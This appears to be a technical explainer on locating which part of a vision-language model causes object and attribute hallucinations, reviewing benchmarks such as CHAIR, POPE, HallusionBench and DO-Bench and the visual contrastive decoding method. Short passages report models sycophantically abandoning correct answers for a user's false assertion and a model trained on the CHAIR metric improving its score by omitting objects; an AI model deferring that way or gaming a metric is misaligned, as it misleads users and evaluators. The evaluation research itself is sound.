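# Locating which component of a multimodal model a false claim came from

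## The parts of a vision-language model and what it means to blame one

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, and answer questions about pictures. Most published designs connect an image-processing network to a large language model, the kind of network behind text chatbots. Vision-language models sometimes make false claims about images. The best-known kind is object hallucination, a claim that an object is in the image when it is not, but models also get colors, counts and positions wrong. To reduce these errors, a developer has to decide which part of the model to change, and a wrong answer alone does not show which part that is.

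If a vision-language model is shown a picture of a blue banana, such as Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues used in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), and is asked "What color is this banana?", it may answer "yellow."

### From pixels to a word

The picture first enters the vision encoder, a network that divides the image into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaVA, a widely studied family of open models, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. If the output includes the color blue, it is encoded as a pattern in these numbers, without an explicit label.

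The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because its own word vectors have a different length and organization. A set of layers called the connector translates them. Designs differ in how much they compress, as Li, Tang and colleagues describe in *Lost in Embeddings* (2025). LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 vectors and stretches each to 4,096 numbers. The connector of Idefics2, another open model, squeezes 576 vectors into 64, and that of Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighboring patches into one, which leaves 144. The translated vectors are the visual tokens. The model lines them up with the vectors for the words of the question, so the whole computation is a chain:

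answer = language model (connector (encoder (image)), question)

Inside the language model, the row of vectors passes through a stack of layers, often about thirty and in large models up to eighty. Each layer updates the running vector x at every position in two steps, which *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) gives as follows ("norm" is a rescaling):

x′ = x + attention (norm (x))
x″ = x′ + feed-forward (norm (x′))

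The attention step has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the other positions are and brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately. Both steps add to the running vector instead of replacing it, so a researcher can ask what a particular head or feed-forward layer contributed.

In most current designs, the visual tokens come before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier positions. The visual tokens therefore contain only information from the image and cannot adapt to the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues note in *Encoded but Unused* (2026). Attention heads at later positions have to retrieve the banana's color. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these logits into probabilities.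 If "yellow" has a higher logit than "blue," "yellow" is the more likely answer.

Some recent models fit this description less well. In Qwen3-VL, according to its developer Qwen (2025), features from three levels of the encoder also enter the first three layers of the language model through separate connectors, so image information reaches the language model by more than one route. Qwen trained the connector by itself first and then trained all the parts together, so each part could adapt to the others. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes "native" models that feed image patches into a single network. One can still ask whether such a model's internal states contain the color, but it has no separate encoder to blame.

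### Where the color can go missing

The color may be missing from the encoder's output. This is most plausible for small objects and coarse images. In an example from *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B failed to locate a swim ring in a large photograph and got its color wrong when capped at 256 visual tokens. The paper's remedy was to raise the cap.

The connector may have lost the color. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbors, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector, and found that roughly half of them changed for LLaVA and Idefics2. They also trained a second network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a row, and the patches showing that number were among the ten hardest to reconstruct. Neither measure proves that information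 is gone. Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed about 90 percent of the neighbors, but using its output instead of its input raised the share of searches for matching bird photographs that had a match in the top five results from 11.7 to 26.4 percent. A poor reconstruction may also reflect the limits of the reconstructing network, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The visual tokens may also contain the color, but the model doesn't use it. The attention heads might draw on the patches of a leaf beside the fruit instead, and the model would answer "green." Or the color might reach the last position, but the language prior outweighs it there. The language prior is the model's tendency to give the typical answer for such a question or object, regardless of the image.

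A *representation failure* is an error in which the model's internal states lack the evidence needed for the right answer. A *utilization failure* is an error in which the internal states contain that evidence, but it does not determine the answer. This distinction follows Veikherman and colleagues. *Prior override* is a utilization failure in which the model gives the answer its language prior favors, so of "yellow" and "green", only "yellow" can be one. If the connector loses the color, the error is a representation failure because the language model never receives the color, but a better encoder might not fix it.

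The answer "yellow" is not enough to establish prior override. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) gives the reason in terms of probability. Suppose the visual signal is pure noise, so that for a given question it is statistically independent of the right answer. Bayes' rule then yields

P(answer | signal, question) = P(answer | question)

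and the best available guess is whatever the prior favors. A model whose encoder missed the color entirely would say "yellow" too, as would a person with closed eyes.

The image can also override the prior. In the experiments of *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge while looking at an image that contradicted it. Their accuracy was 86 to 96 percent without a conflict and 17.7 to 55.7 percent with one, because they reported what the image showed. A model that made this error with a picture of a blue banana would say that bananas are usually blue.

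### What papers mean by "perception failure"

Many papers would call the first of these errors a perception failure, but the phrase has other uses. Ding and colleagues say a model has failed to see when it draws incorrect boxes around the objects in question, which tests only whether it can locate them. A model could box the banana perfectly and have no trace of its color. The reverse also seems to happen. On a set of questions about small objects, InternVL3.5-8B drew the right boxes for 0.5 percent of the questions but answered 52.9 percent correctly. It answered only 35.1 percent correctly with no image, so it was getting some information about those objects from the image.

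In other papers, "perception" describes the question more than the model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) uses the word for errors about properties visible in the image, such as scale or facing direction, and classifies 53 percent of 8,573 failures that way. *HumanSightBench* (2026) measures perception by the share of visual tasks that models get right. With three attempts, models solved an average of 16.0 percent of the counting tasks. By either standard, the yellow answer is a perception failure even if every layer of the model clearly encoded "blue." A high rate of "perception failures" is therefore evidence of representation failures only if the study also examined or intervened on what the model had encoded.

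### Fault as a counterfactual claim

Blaming the connector for the yellow answer means claiming that the model would have answered "blue" with a different connector and everything else the same. In this sense, a component is at fault if changing it alone would have corrected the answer.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the idea to an older kind of captioning system with three separate components. A detector listed words describing the image, a language model composed 500 candidate captions from those words without access to the image, and a reranker picked one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and workers judged the new caption. Over 1,000 images, 57.8 percent of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's output raised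 the figure to 68.0 percent, correcting the language model's to 59.3 percent, and correcting the reranker's to 73.6 percent. All three corrections together raised it to 86.9 percent. The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the better place to invest.

Single captions were harder to explain than averages. For a picture that contained no blender, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake." The detector had listed a blender with a low score, the language model had made an odd sentence out of it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Correcting one component's mistake could also cause a new one. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, removing a nonexistent computer from the detector's list produced a caption with a person in it, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature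 Interactions on Steroids*, attribute such problems to the lack of a specification. In a program that computes taxes, an engineer can check each part against the rules, and fixing one part never makes the result less correct. No such rules exist for the output of a trained detector, and later components may have learned to compensate for its usual mistakes.

Nushi and colleagues could rely on people to read and correct what passed between the components. Nobody can correct a vector of 4,096 numbers by hand, so researchers who study vision-language models make other changes and watch the answer:

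- A *blank-image control* repeats the question with a black, gray or white image, to see what the model says without visual evidence.
- A *counterfactual image pair* consists of two images that differ in one fact, so that the same question has different right answers.
- *Activation patching* copies internal states from one run into another, to see whether the answer changes.
- *Ablation* disables a component, to see what the model does without it.

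Two other tools only read the internal states. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to extract a fact from those states, and the *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest there. Either can provide evidence that the internal states contained the color, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether a change at that point would have altered the answer.

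### Errors with more than one sufficient repair

Suppose that, for the banana, the image adds 2 to the score of "blue," the language prior adds 3 to the score of "yellow," and no other word is in contention. The margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, is 2 − 3 = −1 for "blue" over "yellow," so the model prefers "yellow," with a probability of about 73 percent. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses the same quantity for yes-or-no questions, with zero as the decision boundary. Any model's scores can be split this way. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the language prior as the probability of an answer given the text alone, and the image's contribution as the change in log-probability once the model also has the image. By definition, the log of the prior and the image's contribution add up to the answer's log-probability given both text and image, so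 the split does not show that one component supplies the evidence and another the prior.

| Change to the model | Evidence for "blue" | Prior for "yellow" | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −1 | yellow |
| Much stronger evidence | 4 | 3 | +1 | blue |
| Much weaker prior | 2 | 1 | +1 | blue |
| Slightly stronger evidence | 2.6 | 3 | −0.4 | yellow |
| Slightly weaker prior | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | yellow |
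| Both slight changes | 2.6 | 2.4 | +0.2 | blue |

Under the counterfactual test, what is at fault depends on how large a change we consider. Either of the large changes corrects the answer on its own, so the weak evidence and the strong prior are both at fault, and it makes no sense to ask which was the real source. If we consider only the slight changes, neither is at fault alone, because it takes both changes to correct the answer.

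The example also shows that the type of failure doesn't fully determine the remedy. This error is a prior override, because the evidence is present but the model gave the prior's answer. An encoder that doubled the evidence would still fix it, and so would attention heads that made greater use of the evidence already there. When the evidence for "blue" is zero, however, weakening the prior can at best produce a tie, and the only real repair is to get the color into the model.

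### Why the distinction matters

The possible remedies require different engineering work. A developer can build a better encoder, give it more detailed images, or improve how the language model finds and uses what the visual tokens contain. Veikherman and colleagues attribute most errors in the two models they studied to this last step and see the larger opportunity there. Post-training, the late stage that shapes how a model responds, might change how readily the model gives the typical answer or responds that it cannot tell.

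Extra computation can be wasted if it goes to the wrong component. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B either more visual tokens or room to reason step by step, with a vote over five attempts. On questions about small objects, more tokens raised accuracy from 59.2 to 82.7 percent, while reasoning left it at 58.1. On math problems with figures, more tokens raised accuracy only from 39.8 to 42.2 percent, while reasoning raised it to 70.6. On images edited to contradict a common expectation, accuracy reached only 10.8 percent with both.

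Remedies that delete a prior, restore lost evidence or redirect attention can also be expected to cause different failures, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. When an image is ambiguous, suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference, such as that a banana in a dark photograph is probably yellow.

Nearly all the evidence on these questions concerns still images and open-weight models of roughly 3 to 90 billion parameters, which anyone can download. Methods that read or alter a model's internal states need access to its parameters, which the developers of the strongest commercial models do not release. *HumanSightBench* covers one such commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, but a benchmark of this kind can only count the model's wrong answers.

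## What object-hallucination benchmarks can say about cause

An object-hallucination benchmark compares a model's claims about an image with a list of the objects in it. Older benchmarks count the false claims, and some later ones also try to sort them by cause. DO-Bench (April 2026) does this by varying the image and the accompanying text separately.

### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

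Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR for the captioning systems of the time. It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds and written captions. A program searches a generated caption for these 80 kinds, using a list of synonyms, and checks each one it finds against the human labels and captions. There are two scores:

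CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

One system generated the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. On the main test set, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object ranged from 7.4 to 17.7 percent across systems.

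Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for causes. They trained an image model that predicted objects from the picture alone and a language model that predicted each word from the preceding words alone. Then they checked which of the two a captioning system's errors resembled. One system mentioned a nonexistent fork in its caption for a picture of a plate of broccoli. The language model's top guesses for that word were "fork," "spoon" and "bowl," while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. In general, systems that hallucinated more made errors more like the language model's.

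A system that gets too little from the image also has to rely on common word sequences, so such a resemblance does not mean that the language side was at fault. One of the experiments fits this explanation. Rohrbach and colleagues retrained a version of a captioning system without attention, this time removing the spatial layout of the image features. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 14.2 to 25.7 percent. The versions that hallucinated more again made errors that resembled the language model's, even though the change was to the visual input.

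CHAIR scores also depend on how much a model says. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average when the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption," and its CHAIRi rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent. A model can therefore improve its score by leaving objects out. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), using CHAIR as the training reward cut the share of present objects that the captions mentioned from 71.3 to 20.6 percent. The model's low CHAIRi of 6.3 percent is therefore not evidence that it saw any better.

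### POPE and its adversarial questions

Li, Du and colleagues replaced captions with direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their benchmark, POPE, has six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It comes in three versions, which differ only in how they select the absent objects:

- *Random* questions name any absent kind of object.
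- *Popular* questions name the absent kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- *Adversarial* questions name the absent kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). A model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7 percent F1 and 50 percent accuracy. Three of the five models in the original study came close to this, answering "yes" to at least 95 percent of the questions.

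InstructBLIP, the most accurate of the five models, scored 88.7 percent on the random questions, 81.4 on the popular ones and 74.4 on the adversarial ones. It correctly answered "yes" for between 93 and 94 percent of the present objects in every version, so almost all of the decline came from false "yes" answers. The published scores imply that it answered "yes" for 16 percent of the random absent objects, 31 percent of the popular ones and 45 percent of the adversarial ones.

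A language prior is a natural explanation for this pattern. Tables and chairs often appear together in text, so a language model given that there is a table can predict "chair" without using the image. The captions also fit this explanation. In the four models that Li and colleagues examined, roughly half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most common kinds in MSCOCO, which supplied much of the data for training such models to follow instructions about images.

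But tables and chairs also appear together in photographs, so a vision encoder may have learned this association too, and may produce similar vectors for a dining room with chairs and one without. *Causal-HalBench*, a benchmark that uses counterfactual images, attributes object hallucination mainly to such associations, which it describes as triggered by the visual context. If so, the adversarial questions can show that a model has learned an association, but not which component learned it.

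The total score also can't distinguish a representation failure from a utilization failure. A model whose visual tokens are the same with or without a chair can report as many absent chairs as a model whose tokens differ but whose attention heads fail to retrieve the difference. Comparing scores across POPE's versions doesn't help either, because both models would rely on a prior that is stronger for a chair beside a table than for a random object.

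### Wrong labels

POPE counts some correct answers as errors because some of its labels are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) revised the benchmark earlier, correcting labels such as a plate marked as a bowl and dropping cases that even people could not decide. For the later *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus. Of the questions with the official answer "yes," 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. In one image, the official "motorcycle" was a scooter. Of the questions with the official answer "no," 1.7 percent were wrong and 4.3 percent were ambiguous, often because the object was small or partly hidden.

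These mistakes are concentrated in the popular and adversarial questions, where 2.6 and 2.2 percent of the "no" labels were wrong, compared with 0.3 percent of the random ones. Objects that usually appear with what is in the photograph are more likely to be there despite the label, so a few apparent hallucinations on adversarial questions are correct observations.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. Ovis2-8B had appeared to deny 210 of 1,500 present objects, but after the correction it denied about 64 of 1,180. By F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the random questions, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the original labels had wrongly marked some absent objects as present and so counted the models' "yes" answers as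 correct.

A wrong label is worse than random noise for finding the cause of an error. If a label wrongly lists a motorcycle next to a scooter, a model that says there is no motorcycle is correct, but a researcher who trusts the label would look for the component that failed to detect it. If the model's internal states contain no trace of a motorcycle, the case would look like a clear representation failure.

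### Sorting errors by pairs of answers

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, tried to infer causes from answers alone by asking the same question under two conditions. The benchmark has 1,129 yes-or-no questions and 346 images, 181 of them edited by people. Some questions require an image, such as whether two orange circles are the same size. For these, the team compared answers given with an original image and with an edited one. Other questions can be answered from general knowledge, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and for these the baseline is the question without an image.

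A decision tree then assigns each failure to a category. A confident wrong answer without an image counts as "language hallucination." So does a wrong answer about an edited image if the model gave the same answer, correctly, for the original image or without an image. Most other wrong or uncertain answers about an image count as "visual illusion," and the rest are "mixed." In one case, the editors had swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, still gave the answer that fits the real map, which the tree classifies as language hallucination.

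By this method, 21.9 percent of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46.2 percent were visual illusions and 32.0 percent were mixed. For BLIP2-T5, language hallucinations and visual illusions were about equally common, at 41.6 and 40.4 percent. For Qwen-VL, language hallucinations made up 0.9 percent of failures and visual illusions 88.1 percent.

These percentages describe patterns of answers, and several causes can produce the same pattern. GPT-4V would also have repeated its answer about Delaware if its encoder had failed to capture the small labels on the map. Whenever an edit reverses the right answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that is right before the edit and wrong after it must have given the same answer twice, so the repetition adds no information about the cause. Conversely, a model that gets the original image wrong because of a strong prior is classified under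 "visual illusion." Qwen-VL answered both halves of a pair correctly less often than random guessing would (5.9 percent of questions, against 15.6), so its 88.1 percent is weak evidence about its encoder.

Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, divide false answers differently, by whether the text, the image or the combination makes them likely. If I is the image, Q the question, A the right answer and A* the false one, the definitions are:

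- Language prior: P(A* | Q) > P(A | Q)
- Image prior: P(A* | I) > P(A | I)
- Language-image prior: P(A* | I, Q) > P(A | I, Q)

The first two conditions can both be true of the same error. The third cannot identify a cause, because it is true of every error in which the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the right one, including errors where the encoder lost the evidence.

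HalLoc's "language prior" and "language-image prior" labels record how the dataset's builders found a false answer, so they also don't come from observing a model make the error. Park and colleagues collected statistics on which objects, attributes and scenes occur together, then had GPT-4 choose false answers from the resulting candidates and insert them into correct texts. This produced 155,953 samples for training hallucination detectors. The underlying collection of false answers has 16,546 labeled "language prior" and 42,671 labeled "language-image prior." Another 64,129 have neither label and came from an existing dataset's wrong options or from the actual mistakes of two models.

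In a separate test, Park and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions based on each kind of prior. Accuracy on attributes was 47 percent for the language prior and 52 percent for the image prior. On scenes it was 35 and 33 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, but about 80 percent of the answers were "yes." A general tendency to agree could explain much of that result.

### DO-Bench: changing the text and the image separately

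DO-Bench has 124 scenes, mostly generated images with local edits. Each scene contains one object that is unusual there and lacks one that would be typical. The model answers ten questions per scene, 1,240 in all, about whether one of these objects is present.

Eight of the ten questions use the full scene. Four of these ask about the present object, with text that casts increasing doubt on its presence, from a neutral question at level 0 to sentences such as "I am certain there is no object in the image." The other four ask about the absent object, with text that increasingly favors its presence. The last two questions ask about the present object in the neutral wording but show less of the scene. The first shows the object with its immediate surroundings (the "cluster" view), and the second shows a close crop.

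The first of DO-Bench's two scores averages the model's denials of the present object in the two closer views:

PerceptionAbility = 1 − (denial rate in cluster view + denial rate in crop) / 2

The second, PriorRobust, measures how well the model holds up as the text grows stronger. It is based on the area under the curve of error rates from level 0 to level 3. A simple version, which gives both objects equal weight and calculates the area with straight lines between the levels, is:

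area = (e₀/2 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃/2) / 3
PriorRobust = 1 − (area for present object + area for absent object) / 2

Suppose a model denies that the present object is there in 12 percent of the cluster views and 8 percent of the crops. Its PerceptionAbility is 1 − (0.12 + 0.08)/2, or 90 percent. In the full scenes, it denies the object 20, 50, 70 and 100 percent of the time as the text grows stronger, which gives an area of (10 + 50 + 70 + 50)/3 = 60 percent. For the absent object, false "yes" rates of 10, 10, 30 and 30 percent give an area of 20 percent. PriorRobust is then 1 − (0.60 + 0.20)/2, or 60 percent. On DO-Bench's interpretation, this model perceives objects well but tends to follow the text when it conflicts with the image.

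| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.5 | 78.3 | 14.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 47.6 | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 56.3 | 66.9 | 49.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.2 | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8 | 81.5 | 56.5 |
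| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (thinking) | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The open models differ far more in PriorRobust than in PerceptionAbility. The three closed models have the highest PriorRobust scores by a wide margin, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score no higher on PerceptionAbility than several small open models. Larger size does not guarantee robustness, since the InternVL2.5 model with 8 billion parameters has a higher PriorRobust score than the versions with 38 and 78 billion.

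DO-Bench also combined all four levels of text with all three views for four InternVL2.5 models. Stronger text increased denials in every view, and closer views reduced them at every level of text. Except in the 4B model, which denied nearly everything under the strongest text, the curves for the three views were roughly parallel. This pattern fits the additive margin in the banana example, and many of these errors likewise had more than one sufficient repair.

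### What a closer view changes

PerceptionAbility cannot rule out a general bias toward answering "yes," because none of the closer views comes with a question about an absent object. A model that always says "yes" scores 100 percent. InstructBLIP-7B is one of the highest-scoring open models, at 89.1 percent, but its published totals imply that it said "yes" to 93 percent of the questions about absent objects. Those questions came with text that encouraged a "yes," so the 93 percent doesn't measure a general bias.

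Even when a closer view does correct a denial, there are three possible explanations. Many models resize an image before encoding it, so the object covers more patches in a crop, and the encoder can capture details it lost in the full scene. That would make the original error a representation failure. The crop also removes other objects that could draw the attention heads away, which would point to a utilization failure. Finally, it removes much of the scene that made the object unusual, so it may weaken the prior. DO-Bench suggests that many of the denials come from insufficient use of localized evidence, but the experiment fits all three explanations.

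To separate them, a researcher could enlarge the object without removing its surroundings, or blank out the surroundings without enlarging the object. DO-Bench's own checks address other concerns. Changing the margin around the crop by 10 or 20 percent usually moved PerceptionAbility by only a few points. Visible traces of image editing did not correlate significantly with false "yes" answers, and a set of 50 real photographs produced the same general trends.

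### Expectation or deference

The word "prior" in PriorRobust is also questionable. A language prior is something the model has learned, whereas "I am certain there is no object in the image" is a statement by the user. The image, the object and the model's learned expectation about that object all stay the same from level 0 to level 3, so the added text causes any increase in errors. A model that yields to this text may be deferring to a confident user, which is known as sycophancy. If its internal states represent the object, the error is still a utilization failure, but it isn't a prior override.

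PriorRobust doesn't isolate deference either, because the area under the curve includes errors at level 0, where the user applies no pressure. Those errors could come from a learned expectation or a weak encoder. The published figures imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" in about 22 percent of the full scenes that contained the object and 62 percent of those that didn't. A model that ignored the images could produce this reversal by following either the user or its own expectations, since both favor the wrong answer in DO-Bench.

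One way to separate deference to the user from learned expectation is to test cases where the two conflict. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) describes a design that keeps the image and question fixed and varies a sentence of accompanying text. A false sentence always contradicts the image, but it also contradicts common sense when the image is normal and agrees with common sense when the image is abnormal. If a model accepted false sentences equally often in both cases, deference would be the simpler explanation. If it accepted them mainly when they matched common sense, learned expectation would be contributing, although abnormal images may also be harder to recognize.

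*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) also tests objects that are unexpectedly present or absent, but the expectation comes from the scene rather than from a user's assertion. These errors are closer to prior override, though as with POPE, it is unclear whether the expectation is in the encoder or the language model.

A model's written reasoning, when available, may contain further clues. The scoring rules in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) identify cases where a model reaches the right answer through valid visual reasoning, then switches to the user's wrong answer without citing anything new in the image. Such a transcript is good evidence that the model had the relevant information, at least if the written reasoning reflects how it reached its first answer.

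A model can also defer to the prompt when it has hardly any learned expectation about the answer. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt overstated the number of objects, such as by asking the model to describe four waterlilies when the image had three. Four waterlilies are no more typical than three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but they increasingly repeated the prompt's number as the count rose. This may be because larger numbers are harder to read from the visual tokens. If so, a weakness in vision would again be contributing to what looks like a failure to resist the text.

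## Blanking, blurring or subtracting the image

The simplest way to look for a language prior is to remove the image and repeat the question. If a model answers "yellow" to "What color is this banana?" both with the photograph and with a gray rectangle in its place, this suggests that the answer came from the prior.

Evaluators often apply this control to a whole benchmark. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 960 questions with and without the image. Models that required an image received a plain gray one instead. Accuracy was 57 to 94 percent with the image and 49 to 60 percent without. The study then repeated its main analysis on only the questions each model had missed without the image (317 to 498 per model), to avoid counting lucky guesses as evidence that the model had used the image.

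The inference is weaker for a single answer. If the banana is yellow, the image and the prior both support "yellow," and either alone might have produced the answer. If the banana is blue, an unchanged answer of "yellow" is consistent with either a representation failure or a utilization failure.

### Splitting the answer margin

Comparing scores reveals more than comparing answers. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, use Bayes' rule to split the log-odds of "yes" over "no" into two terms:

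log [P(yes | image, question) / P(no | image, question)]
= log [P(image | yes, question) / P(image | no, question)] + log [P(yes | question) / P(no | question)]

The first term on the right measures how much better the image fits a "yes" than a "no," and the second is the language prior. As in the banana example, the margin is their sum:

answer margin = visual evidence + language prior

The model's margin on a blank image estimates the prior. Subtracting that from its margin on the original image estimates the visual evidence, which nobody can compute directly.

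In the blue banana example, the margin for "blue" over "yellow" was −1 with the photograph. Suppose it is −3 with a gray image. The visual evidence is then −1 − (−3) = +2. The photograph raised the probability of "blue" from about 5 to 27 percent, but the model answers "yellow" both times, so someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that the photograph had no effect.

The estimate is valid only if a blank image gives the model no information about the answer. This is plausible for a question about the color of a banana, but not for "Is there a chair in the image?" A gray rectangle contains no chair, so the model should say "no," and the researcher would mistake this correct answer for a prior against chairs.

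### Visual contrastive decoding

If a degraded image reveals the prior, a developer can try to subtract it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model twice for every word, once with the image and once with a noisy copy, and combining the logits:

new score = (1 + α) × score with image − α × score with noisy image

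Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) penalizes words that a model finds probable when noise obscures the image. The VCD paper illustrates this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As noise increased, "black" became less probable and the models favored "yellow" and "green." The paper sets α, the strength of the penalty, to 1.

Many of those words are good choices, such as the ones grammar requires. VCD therefore has a cutoff that excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable token, given the original image. It then uses the subtraction to choose only among the remaining tokens.

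The log-odds split shows what the subtraction does. If the noise removes all the visual evidence and leaves the prior intact, then

new margin = (1 + α) × (evidence + prior) − α × prior
= (1 + α) × evidence + prior

With α = 1, VCD doubles the evidence and keeps the prior, although people usually describe it as removing the prior. For the blue banana, the new margin is 2 × 2 − 3 = +1, so the answer changes to "blue." The table compares this with three other invented cases. All margins are for the right answer over the wrong one.

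| Case | Margin with image | Margin with noise | Visual evidence | Margin after subtraction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue banana | −1 | −3 | +2 | +1 | right |
| Blue banana, color lost in the encoder | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | wrong |
| Vinyl jacket that looks like leather | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | wrong, with more confidence |
| Blue banana, very strong prior | −2.5 | −6 | +3.5 | +1 | wrong, because of the cutoff |

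In the last case, the subtraction favors "blue," but the cutoff has already excluded it because it is only 8 percent as probable as "yellow" with the original image. The same thing happens whenever the wrong answer leads by more than the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

With α = 1, VCD can reverse a wrong answer only if the model favors that answer more than twice as strongly with the noisy image as with the real one. Such an error is a prior override, in which the visual evidence supports the right answer but is too weak to outweigh the model's prior. VCD can't supply visual evidence that never reached the language model, and it amplifies misleading evidence.

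*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes methods that instead subtract the scores the model gives without any image, after a deceptive instruction, or for a different crop. *ClearSight* (2025) points out that VCD's second run makes the model much slower and that subtracting the prior can make the text less coherent.

### Where VCD's gains came from

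Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points. This gain may not mean that the prior caused the errors that disappeared, because Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found two other explanations for it in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*.

One effect of subtracting the noisy image's scores, as visual contrastive decoding (VCD) does, is a general push toward "yes." On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs, half of which have the answer "yes," LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2 percent of the time with the clean image and 28.2 percent with the noisy one, as expected if noise hides the objects. Subtracting scores that lean toward "no" moves the answers toward "yes," and VCD raised the share to 46.4 percent. Since the model had been answering "no" too often, its accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On adversarial questions about photographs from another collection,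 GQA, the model was already answering "yes" too often. VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

Yin and colleagues then tried tricks unrelated to priors. One was to change the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close, which gave 89.6 percent accuracy on the same MSCOCO questions, a bigger gain than VCD's.

The other explanation is the cutoff. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with a baseline that draws each answer at random according to its probability. When asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so the baseline would answer wrongly about one time in eleven. The cutoff removes this risk by excluding "yes", without any subtraction. On the adversarial GQA questions, accuracy was 75.1 percent with the baseline, 76.3 with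 the cutoff alone and 76.4 with full VCD. On the random GQA questions, the figures were 83.8, 85.4 and 86.6, so the subtraction may have helped there.

VCD showed no real improvement on captions either. When LLaVA-1.5-7B always chose its most probable token, it increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6 to 25.4 percent.

Yin and colleagues conclude that VCD's gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination. That is a little too strong, because a trick that matches VCD's accuracy may correct different answers. But a higher POPE score after subtraction is not evidence that the prior caused the errors.

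### VISOR and errors about attributes

Zhang, Zhan and Wang applied the log-odds split to attributes in their diagnostic framework, VISOR. They asked questions such as whether a jacket is leather, where a gray image is less obviously evidence for "no." The right answer was "no" for 3,597 of the questions. Three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters answered each of these once with the photograph and once with a gray image, which gave 10,791 cases.

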